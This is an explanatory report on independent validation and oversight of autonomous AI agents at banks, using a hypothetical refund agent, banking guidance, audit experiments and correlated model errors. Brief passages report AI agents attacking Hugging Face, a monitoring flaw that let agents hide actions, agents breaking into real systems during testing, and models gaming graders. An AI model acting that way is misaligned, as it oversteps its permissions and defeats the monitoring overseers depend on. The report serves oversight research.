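# Independent validation and oversight of autonomous AI agents

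## What is independent oversight, and what do AI agents change?

Independent oversight of an automated system means having it checked by people who did not build it and who gain nothing from its approval. Banks have done this for decades with the statistical models behind loans and risk measurement. Doing it for AI agents is newer. An agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools such as payment systems, databases or a browser. Its operator is the organisation that deploys it and is accountable for what it does. The provider is the company that supplies the underlying AI model or the finished agent.

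A hypothetical bank lets an agent handle customers' refund requests. The agent reads each request, looks up the account, works out whether the bank owes the money and, if so, pays. It issues 50,000 refunds a day, averaging £40, or £2 million in total. One refund in 1,000 is wrong, which makes 50 wrong refunds a day, worth about £2,000 if they are of average size.

An outsider, such as a new member of the bank's board, would want to know who checked the agent before it could pay anyone, whether that person could have refused to approve it, who in the bank knows that it is running, and who is told when it starts to fail. The engineers who built the agent could probably answer these questions, but the board member would have no independent evidence that their answers were true.

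### The cycle that bank supervisors set out

In April 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), gave their banks a detailed way of answering such questions. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter, dealt with quantitative models, which turn input data into estimates such as the chance that a borrower will default. A model can do damage either because it is wrong or because someone applies a sound model to a job it does not suit.

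The oversight cycle covers a model's whole life. Developers start from a written statement of purpose, document their theory and data, and test the model, including on extreme inputs. The next step is validation, a documented examination of whether a system does what it should and where it fails. In general, the validators neither built the model nor use it. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank should keep the model out of use, or restrict it very tightly, until somebody fixes them. The bank also records the model in a firm-wide inventory, which lists each model's purpose, inputs and outputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned validations. The equivalent for agents is the register, which also records each agent's permissions and components. Staff monitor the model while it runs, and under SR 11-7 the bank reviewed every model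 at least once a year. Internal audit checks the whole process, including whether validations happen on time, whether the inventory is complete, and whether the validators have a real incentive to report problems.

This division of work is commonly called the three lines. The first line is the business unit that builds or runs the model, the second is the staff who control risk and validate, and the third is the auditors who check both. SR 11-7 uses the terms ownership, controls and compliance instead, with internal audit separate, but the division is much the same. The supervisors also added a rule to protect it, which says that auditors who have done some of the validation should not audit the overall framework.

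The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is *effective challenge*, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a system changed. Organisational separation is not enough, because it does not guarantee that anyone acts on the criticism. The Federal Reserve and OCC said effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and suggested testing influence by looking for actual cases in which a validation changed a model or its use. A team that has approved everything for five years may have been reviewing excellent models, or it may have no power to change them.

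On 17 April 2026 the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, keeps the cycle and defines effective challenge in almost the same terms, but is less demanding. It drops the fixed annual review, and the timing of validation now depends on factors such as the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. How strictly a bank treats a model depends largely on materiality, which combines exposure (how much of the bank's business relies on the output) with purpose (models that serve regulatory requirements generally count as riskier). A bank may only need to identify an immaterial model and watch whether it grows in importance. Validation still normally comes before first use, but when the business need is urgent, a bank can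 use the model first, with limits on its use or closer monitoring until it is validated.

The new text is also explicitly non-binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect it to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative or agentic AI.

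The case for applying its principles to agents anyway is that agents pose a similar problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes model-risk management as a general discipline for any institution that delegates consequential decisions to models and bears the cost of their errors itself. The refund agent's bank fits that description, since it pays for the agent's 50 daily mistakes.

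### Validation of a credit score

Credit scoring is a long-established example of what validators do. The OCC had separate guidance on examining credit scoring models from 1997 until April 2026, when *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that introduced the new model risk guidance, rescinded it. Suppose a bank's model estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within two years. Both the old and new versions of the supervisors' model risk guidance divide its validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

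To assess conceptual soundness, a validator reads the developers' evidence and looks for weak choices in the model's design. The validator asks why the developers chose these variables and whether the borrowers in the data resemble the people now applying, since the bank may have built the model on long-standing customers and then used it on new ones. The validator also makes small changes to the inputs. If an extra £100 of annual income moves the estimate from 6% to 2%, the model is unstable, however good its average accuracy.

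Outcomes analysis compares the estimates with what borrowers did. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 200 of them should default. If the defaults were independent, the count would seldom differ from 200 by more than about 30, so 350 defaults would suggest a fault in the model or a change in the economy. Ranking needs a separate test, because a model can rank borrowers correctly by risk and still make every estimate too low. The full result takes two years. For models with long horizons, SR 11-7 recommended early-warning measures that start very soon after launch.

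In ongoing monitoring, staff check whether the model still performs as conditions change and whether the bank is still running the model it approved. They verify the data feeds and code, compare the scores with an outside benchmark such as credit-bureau data, and count how often loan officers override the model's answer. The Federal Reserve and OCC said a high override rate was often a sign that the model needed revision.

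### What an agent consists of

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges, but its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives a practical list of components. The refund agent's model is a language model, which interprets the customer's request and plans a series of steps. Its instructions are text in which the bank sets out the agent's role and the refund policy. Its memory holds information from earlier exchanges or outside sources. It acts through tools, one that looks up transactions and another that sends money. Its permissions, which IMDA lists among an agent's controls, determine what it may see, use or change. A credit-scoring model has no equivalent of these tools and little need for permissions.

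An assessment of an AI agent should cover the whole deployed system. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose first author is a former acting head of the OCC, proposes a standard record of evidence about an agent's reliability. The record applies to the deployed system, which includes the model and its version, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment and the accountable owner. In the paper's example, a product with live credentials poses a very different kind of risk than the same product in a sealed test environment with read-only access, so a provider's own test results can only be part of the evidence.

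What an agent can do is separate from how freely it decides. IMDA calls the range of possible actions the action-space, which depends on the agent's tools and permissions. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to decide how to reach its goal, and it depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA's scale of involvement runs from a person approving every action, to approval at significant steps, to approval only at critical ones, to a person observing and perhaps auditing afterwards. A coding assistant that can access a firm's entire codebase but needs a programmer's approval for every edit has a large action-space and little autonomy. The refund agent is nearly the opposite, since it can do almost nothing except pay refunds but needs no approval to pay them.

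In several of the uses that financial firms report, an agent's work still goes through a person. According to Hsu and colleagues, agents at the Singaporean bank DBS draft credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, and people at the payments company Stripe review the more than 1,300 agent-produced code changes it merges each week. But the number of agents is growing. The US bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform, and at that scale it becomes hard to answer the board member's second question, who knows what is running.

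### Where the old assumptions give way

SR 11-7 dates from a time of scorecards and trading-risk models, and it makes several assumptions that hold for them. At least four of these assumptions hold less well for agents, though most had already failed for older automated systems.

Under the 2011 definition, a model produces an estimate, which is then reported to someone who makes a decision. The refund agent makes the payment itself. No loan officer decides whether to accept its output, so there are no overrides to count, and the bank loses one of the signals it relied on for monitoring. Complaints are a poor replacement. The Federal Reserve and OCC noted in 2011 that model users seldom challenge results that favour them, and the same is surely true of bank customers. Customers who are wrongly refused a refund will call the bank, but most of those who are overpaid will not.

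Some systems acted without human approval long before language models. Hsu and colleagues give card-fraud screening as an example of their highest tier of autonomy, because the software approves or declines a payment within milliseconds and nobody confirms the decision. But that software chooses between two actions under rules fixed in advance. An agent can combine look-ups, messages and payments in an order that nobody specified, so a validator has to examine whole sequences of actions as well as single decisions.

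Older systems mostly did meet the assumption of repeatability. A credit-scoring model normally returns the same score when it is given the same application twice, so a test in March is evidence of how the model will behave in April. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models, running each task five times. One group of tasks came from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service in which agents issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. The adjustable randomness was set to zero where the models allowed it. Results still varied from run to run, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run.

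Their measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, and so do five failures, because the measure separates consistency from accuracy and an agent that always fails is predictable. Four successes out of five give only 0.36, and three give 0.04. Over 24 months of model releases, the researchers found large gains in capability but small gains in reliability overall. In the τ-bench tests, every model's most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund, although the latest models broke the rules much less often. The evidence is limited because it covers two benchmarks, the τ-bench part used only 26 tasks, another language model judged the violations, and the newest agents ran on models from mid-2026. It is still enough to show that a validator who replays one refund request and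 sees the right answer cannot conclude that the agent would get it right every time.

The steps an agent takes to reach an answer can also vary. In *Recursive Governance*, a preprint on inventories of agents, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out that the randomness in older models was bounded and well understood, whereas an agent given identical requests may call different tools in a different order. Testers also can't list every dangerous case beforehand. They can test the extremes of each field in a loan application because the set of fields is fixed, but a customer's message can contain anything. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* treats the inability to enumerate dangerous scenarios as the normal condition of agentic AI.

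SR 11-7 also called for controls on a model's code, so that only approved people could alter it and every change left a record. Such controls work when only the bank's own staff can change the model, which was no longer true when banks bought scores from outside. On 17 March 2022 the credit bureau Equifax altered code on a server that fed its scoring models. Until 8 April, the server calculated facts that depended on the date, such as whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2025), reported Equifax's finding that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, and thousands may have got worse credit terms as a result, although the lenders who bought the scores had changed nothing. The CFPB's summary of the case, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services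 LLC*, says that Equifax had put "test code" into a live system. Equifax paid a $15 million penalty, which also covered its handling of consumers' disputes.

An agent can move outside its limits in more ways. Hsu and colleagues list updates to the underlying model, new tools, changed credentials and shifts in the surrounding environment, any of which can cause this without a decision by the institution. Narayanan and Nagaraj are particularly worried about the provider's updates, because an agent that passed validation yesterday may be running today on different weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Memory can also change an agent's behavior without any update, since what the agent stores from earlier customers may affect how it treats later ones.

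Finally, periodic review assumes that errors come to light before they multiply. The supervisors warned in 2011 that a credit model might produce flawed and costly decisions before anyone noticed it deteriorating. Equifax's fault lasted 22 days, and a software fault at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 did its damage in under an hour.

Suppose a provider's update raises the refund agent's error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The bank now issues 500 wrong refunds a day, worth £20,000 at the average refund size. Over 22 days, that comes to 11,000 wrong refunds worth £440,000. The agent still appears to work well, because 99 in every 100 refunds are correct. An employee who checks 100 random refunds each day would find one error on average, but would find none on 37% of days (0.99 to the power of 100). A single error would also be weak evidence that the error rate had risen, because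 the old rate would have produced one in the sample about every ten days.

Errors can also spread between models or agents. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to consider risk across models that share data or assumptions, but Narayanan and Nagaraj object that it offered no procedure for carrying one model's failed validation over to the models that depend on it. Hsu and colleagues add that when many agents run on one platform, an over-broad credential template gives them all the same fault at once, which an assessment of any single agent would miss. If the refund agent's records feed a second agent that flags customers for fraud, a wrong refund gives the second agent false information about a customer, and tests of that agent on clean records would never catch the error.

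## What makes a checker independent, and can another AI be one?

Suppose the bank's validators approve the refund agent and it later turns out to have a serious fault. They may have seen the fault and had a reason to keep quiet, or they may have missed it because they tested the agent the same way its developers did. Guarding against each failure requires a different kind of independence. *Independence of interest* means that the checker loses nothing by reporting a fault, which depends on who pays the checker and who can promote or dismiss them. *Independence of error* means that the checker does not tend to miss the same faults as the builder.

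A checker can have no stake in a launch but lack independent knowledge of how the agent might fail, or vice versa. A consultant on a fixed fee may have no stake in the launch of the refund agent, yet test it only on the tidy sample requests that the developers gave her, in which case she needs better test data. A colleague of the developers who spent years answering customers' complaints may know which messages will confuse the agent, but he will hesitate to report them if his bonus depends on the launch date, so he needs a bonus that doesn't.

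Most validators in a bank are its own employees. They know its systems and can recheck an agent whenever it changes, but the executives who want the agent launched may also influence the validators' budget and careers. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve cites misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as an example of a conflict of interest. An outside auditor has no career in the bank, but the bank usually chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to renew the contract. A publicly appointed checker, such as a supervisor's examiner in a large bank, does not depend on the bank for work. But a public body has to cover many institutions with limited staff, and its examiners start out knowing less about each system than the people who run it.

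### What happened when auditors' pay changed

Some of the best evidence on how much payment matters comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. On paper the rules were strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in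 their sample, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Auditors seem to have often skipped some of the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions for a new system. For two years these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. In the second year their pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

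Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. Duflo and colleagues presume that these plants expected the regulator to receive accurate reports from then on.

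Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), and the improvement also appeared when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems, so it can't come from better auditors having joined the new system. The experiment can't show which part of the package caused the improvement, because every treated plant got all of it, including a fee almost twice the usual one. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

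A bank could copy much of this design. Someone outside the refund business could assign the validators, the bank could pay them the same whether they approve or reject an agent, and another team could repeat one validation in five without warning. It is uncertain how well this would carry over, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. The repeat visits worked because pollution has a physical value that a second person can measure. Refunds are fairly similar, since a second validator can look up the same transactions and work out what the bank owed. An agent that writes investment advice would be much harder to re-check.

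### Reporting lines or rigour

Bankers and supervisors have long relied on organisational structure to protect validators. SR 11-7 and the three lines both reflect that approach. In SR 26-2, however, the Federal Reserve says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk function.

A good argument for the newer view is that a separate department whose staff don't understand language models will only add signatures. A small bank with four modellers may get a better review from a capable colleague than from a distant risk office. The newer view also discourages banks from treating an organisation chart as evidence that somebody looked for faults.

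The Gujarat results suggest a problem with it, though. The auditors there could do rigorous work, and did once the terms changed. Many had not done so under the old terms because their customers had no use for an accurate report. Rigour therefore depends partly on structure, meaning who hires and pays the checker, and a bank can't get it just by asking for it without changing the incentives. Gujarat's old rules on certificates and rotation were also structural, but they achieved little because the plant still chose and paid the auditor.

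SR 26-2 keeps the principle of effective challenge, so the two texts are closer than that one sentence suggests. For the refund agent, it would be reasonable to require both structural independence and rigour. The validators would not report to the head of refunds, and their work would be regularly re-checked for problems they missed.

### When the evidence comes from the provider

Even a checker with no conflict of interest needs something to examine, and the bank in the example did not build its agent's language model. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods that a bank would have for a model it built itself. It still expects validation, by the bank or an outside party, and analysis of how the product performs in use. A hospital model shows what can go wrong when buyers rely on the provider's figures.

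In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record systems to hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients, 7% of which involved sepsis. The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Epic model scored 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported, and missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich).

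Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers replied, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that the company's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not meaningful to doctors. The two sets of figures could therefore differ widely without anyone falsifying them. The result also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83 across several external validations.

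The original model's errors were also not fully independent of doctors' errors, because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect an infection. To that extent it repeated their judgement instead of adding to it. Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed earlier criticisms and let each hospital adjust the model to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, with both versions running side by side. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own tests had put the new version at 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the study supported the provider's figures.

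But a hospital couldn't have relied on them alone. When the researchers set the alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to catch that many was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or set off far too many alarms. Epic also had some influence over this independent test. On its recommendation, the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and had no blood count yet. Those patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

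By August 2025, four years after the critical study, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The researchers had no power to make anyone switch, whereas a validator with enough standing inside a bank could at least insist on it.

The bank that uses the refund agent is in a similar position to those hospitals. It cannot inspect the language model's training, but it can use its payment records to check for itself whether the refunds were correct. It should check its own customers' refunds, using its own definition of a wrong refund. But only someone with access to the provider's systems could find out what changed in last week's update, or whether the model learned during training to do whatever its graders rewarded.

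### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this. Outsiders have usually tested a model in its final form, shortly before release. Those tests could not have caught problems such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, because such problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models for a living and was seeking such work, but the point about timing doesn't depend on its commercial interest.

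Anthropic has gone further and begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, although it can remove customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. If METR thinks the cuts are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

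UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can still publish freely. At the lowest level, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

OpenAI started earlier but has granted less. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's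 AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The company could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI later told them it had fixed the flaws in its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

In mid-November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI described their access as "deep" and said it would include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needed. METR will study alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, chiefly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according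 to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest stay that any of the assessors has announced, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls.

OpenAI's outside assessors work under tighter conditions than an employee would. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI will choose which of its staff Apollo can talk to and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, while Transluce can see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but most of these terms come from the published announcements. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that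 METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed.

Apollo won some protection. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and concludes that OpenAI has chosen credible assessors but has not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access, which is hard to dispute on the published terms.

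Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom supervisors place in large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that both AI companies chose their examiners, which a bank can't do. In Gujarat, plants chose their auditors and controlled the fees, which rewarded leniency. The right to publish without approval offsets some of that pressure, because a company can't suppress an unfavourable report. Limits on access are a separate problem, because if OpenAI decides which documents and employees are relevant, an assessor is more likely to overlook whatever OpenAI has overlooked, even if both are honest.

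### How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

Access can also give checkers more material than people can easily review. Mother Jones reported that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents significantly less reliable than human researchers. The refund agent's bank would have the same problem. At two minutes per refund, checking all 50,000 would take employees about 1,670 hours, or more than 200 people every day, while a second language model could do it overnight.

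Such a model has no salary or career to protect, but it is only as independent of interest as the people who control it. They choose it, write its instructions and decide which of its warnings to act on. If the refund agent's developers do that, they can adjust the checker until the warnings stop, so the validators should control it themselves.

Independence of error is harder to achieve, because many language models learn from similar data and tend to make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set of questions, most with ten options, 349 models picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average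 when two were both wrong, compared with 13% for random choice.

Suppose the bank has a second model recalculate each refund and flag any difference. If both models arrive at the same wrong amount, nobody gets a warning. Buying the second model from another company helps only somewhat. Kim and colleagues found that models had more errors in common when they came from the same developer, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after allowing for these factors. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

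The overlap also distorts grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others without an answer key, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It also rejected right answers that it would not have given, and so underrated the more accurate models. A bank that uses a stronger model to measure its agent's error rate is therefore likely to get too low a figure. The remedy is to calibrate the checker on cases where people have established the right answer.

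Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, approached the problem with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree simply because both are usually right. If their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An earlier measure, called error consistency, subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest possible excess:

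*k* = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher scores mean their mistakes are more alike.

They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models, again without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order. Across 130 models, the researchers also found that more capable models made more similar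 mistakes, even when the models came from different developers.

Both studies used models available by early 2025 and relied mostly on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from an agent's sequence of look-ups and payments. They give a reason to expect overlapping errors in today's systems, but not a figure that a bank could use. A bank would have to measure the overlap on its own cases by planting known faults and recording which ones each checker misses.

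Even a moderate correlation between two checkers' misses lets many more errors past both. Suppose each checker misses 10% of the refund agent's 50 daily errors, or five a day. If *p* is the share that each one misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). That is 1% if their misses are independent (0.1 × 0.1) and 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5 (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09).

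| Correlation between the checkers' misses | Wrong refunds that both miss | Number a day, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 10% | 5 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches slightly less than half of the errors that got past the first, when the bank may have expected it to catch nine in ten. A worse checker that missed 30% of wrong refunds would do better if its misses were independent of the first checker's, because only 3% would go undetected (0.1 × 0.3). That is a reason to combine a language model with something quite different, such as a fixed rule that no refund may exceed the original payment, or an employee who phones a few customers.

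The correlation can also come from shared information. Two unrelated models will make the same mistake if both read the same faulty transaction record, or if the bank gives both the same ambiguous refund policy. Human checkers who read the same record would have the same problem.

### AI agents on the validation team

Banks are also considering using agents to help human validators by reading developers' documents, proposing tests and drafting findings. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, argues that the obvious way to judge such an assistant is misleading. If a bank digitises its records, automates its standard tests and adds an agent all at once, the agent will get credit for faults the standard tests would have found without it.

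The proposed remedy is to build the automated workflow first, without any language model, and then add the agent to do a single task. If the agent fails, the validators can still use the workflow. The agent earns credit for detection only if it finds faults that the workflow has not reported. If an ordinary test could have caught such a fault, the bank adds that test to the workflow, and the agent faces a higher standard in the next round. The agent may propose findings and tests, but it has no authority to skip a required test, approve a model or close a finding.

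Ahmadi Achachlouei tried the scoring method on six versions of an invented credit-scoring model, with five planted faults among them. The workflow reported three of the faults. The trial used five simple scripts, not AI agents, to imitate different kinds of validator. One gave ideal answers. Another only repeated what the workflow had reported, a third asked for more evidence on everything, a fourth treated harmless differences as defects, and a fifth accepted whatever the developers had written. Under ordinary scoring, the four bad scripts got the same results, with four of the six cases right and three of the five faults found. The new method gave all four zero for detection and showed their separate weaknesses.

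The script that treated the developers' claims as true is the most relevant to independence. It endorsed all three false claims. One planted case included a developer's note calling the model's estimates acceptable, although 45 borrowers in one segment had defaulted when the model predicted 20. An AI assistant that reads the developers' documents before looking at the data could easily adopt their view of the model, and so could a human validator.

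No AI agent has gone through this test yet, so it provides no evidence on whether agents make good validators. Ahmadi Achachlouei calculates how much evidence would be needed. An agent that makes no unsupported claims in 12 independent trials could still be making them up to 22% of the time, at 95% confidence, and lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 trials without one. The agent would also have to save enough labour to pay for itself. If it costs $100,000 to set up and $100 per validation, and staff cost $150 an hour, it must save more than 67 hours per validation over ten validations, or 14 hours over 50, after subtracting the time people spend checking its work.

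The trial's own test software also had correlated errors. Three earlier versions passed all their own checks (15, 41 and 62 respectively) but contained nine defects in total. One defect was that the program meant to confirm the credit model's scores reused code from the program that produced them, so a mistake in that code would have appeared in both and the scores would still have matched. The researcher found all nine defects in reviews aided by AI models, but nobody independent has audited the software yet.

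## How is an agent tested before it is given authority?

The validators have to approve the whole refund agent, including its language model, instructions, tools, permissions and memory, along with the bank's rules around it, such as a cap on refund size. A fault in any of these can turn a correct decision into a wrong payment. For example, the model may work out that the bank owes a customer £40, but if it enters "40" into a payment tool that expects pence, the customer gets 40p.

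Hsu and colleagues add to the record the software that runs the model and when that exact combination was in force, so that anyone who reads the approval later can tell which configuration passed. If the agent can hand work to a second agent, the record also covers what the second agent may do on its behalf. A refund agent with no permission to close accounts could still get one closed by asking an agent that has that permission.

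At a bank where thousands of employees build agents on one internal platform, nobody can test each agent from scratch. Hsu and colleagues suggest testing the platform's limits separately. One such limit might be that no agent on the platform can reach data outside its authorised context. If even one agent can, the limit has failed, and every agent whose approval relied on it loses that approval. Limits that hold still don't show that a particular agent does its job well, so each agent also needs its own tests.

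### The mandate

Validation starts with a written mandate, which sets out what the agent may do and under what conditions. Hsu and colleagues divide it into four parts and write it as *S* = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*). *T* is the degree of autonomy, *O* is the agent's intended setting, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the actions it may and may not take, and *C* is the controls around it. This strict form is useful because each entry leads to a test that the agent can fail.

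| Part of the mandate | Entry for the refund agent | Finding that would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Pays without approval, up to a fixed limit | It pays a refund above the limit |
| Setting | Refunds on card purchases | It tries to settle a mortgage complaint |
| Actions | May look up transactions and pay refunds, but may not edit customer details | Its credentials would let it change an address |
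| Controls | No refund may exceed the original payment | The rule is in the manual but missing from the running software |

The agent would fail the third test even if it had never changed an address, because the permission alone contradicts the mandate.

The bank should also set the pass marks before anyone sees the results. Hsu and colleagues call the most important ones floors. An agent that falls below any floor isn't approved, however high its average score. If one floor is that no refund may go to a stranger's account, an agent that makes one such payment fails, even if it handled the other 2,999 test requests perfectly.

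Hsu and colleagues call this record an asserted profile when a bank fills it in from its own documents. It becomes a validated profile when the bank tests the agent in the agent's own environment, and a verified profile when a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests.

### The test environment

The refund agent should be tested without making real payments. IMDA recommends a test environment that mirrors the live one as closely as possible, but warns against giving an agent early access to tools that affect the outside world just to make the test realistic. The refund agent would therefore use copies of the transaction and payment systems with no connection to real accounts or the internet, since agents under test have broken into real companies' systems.

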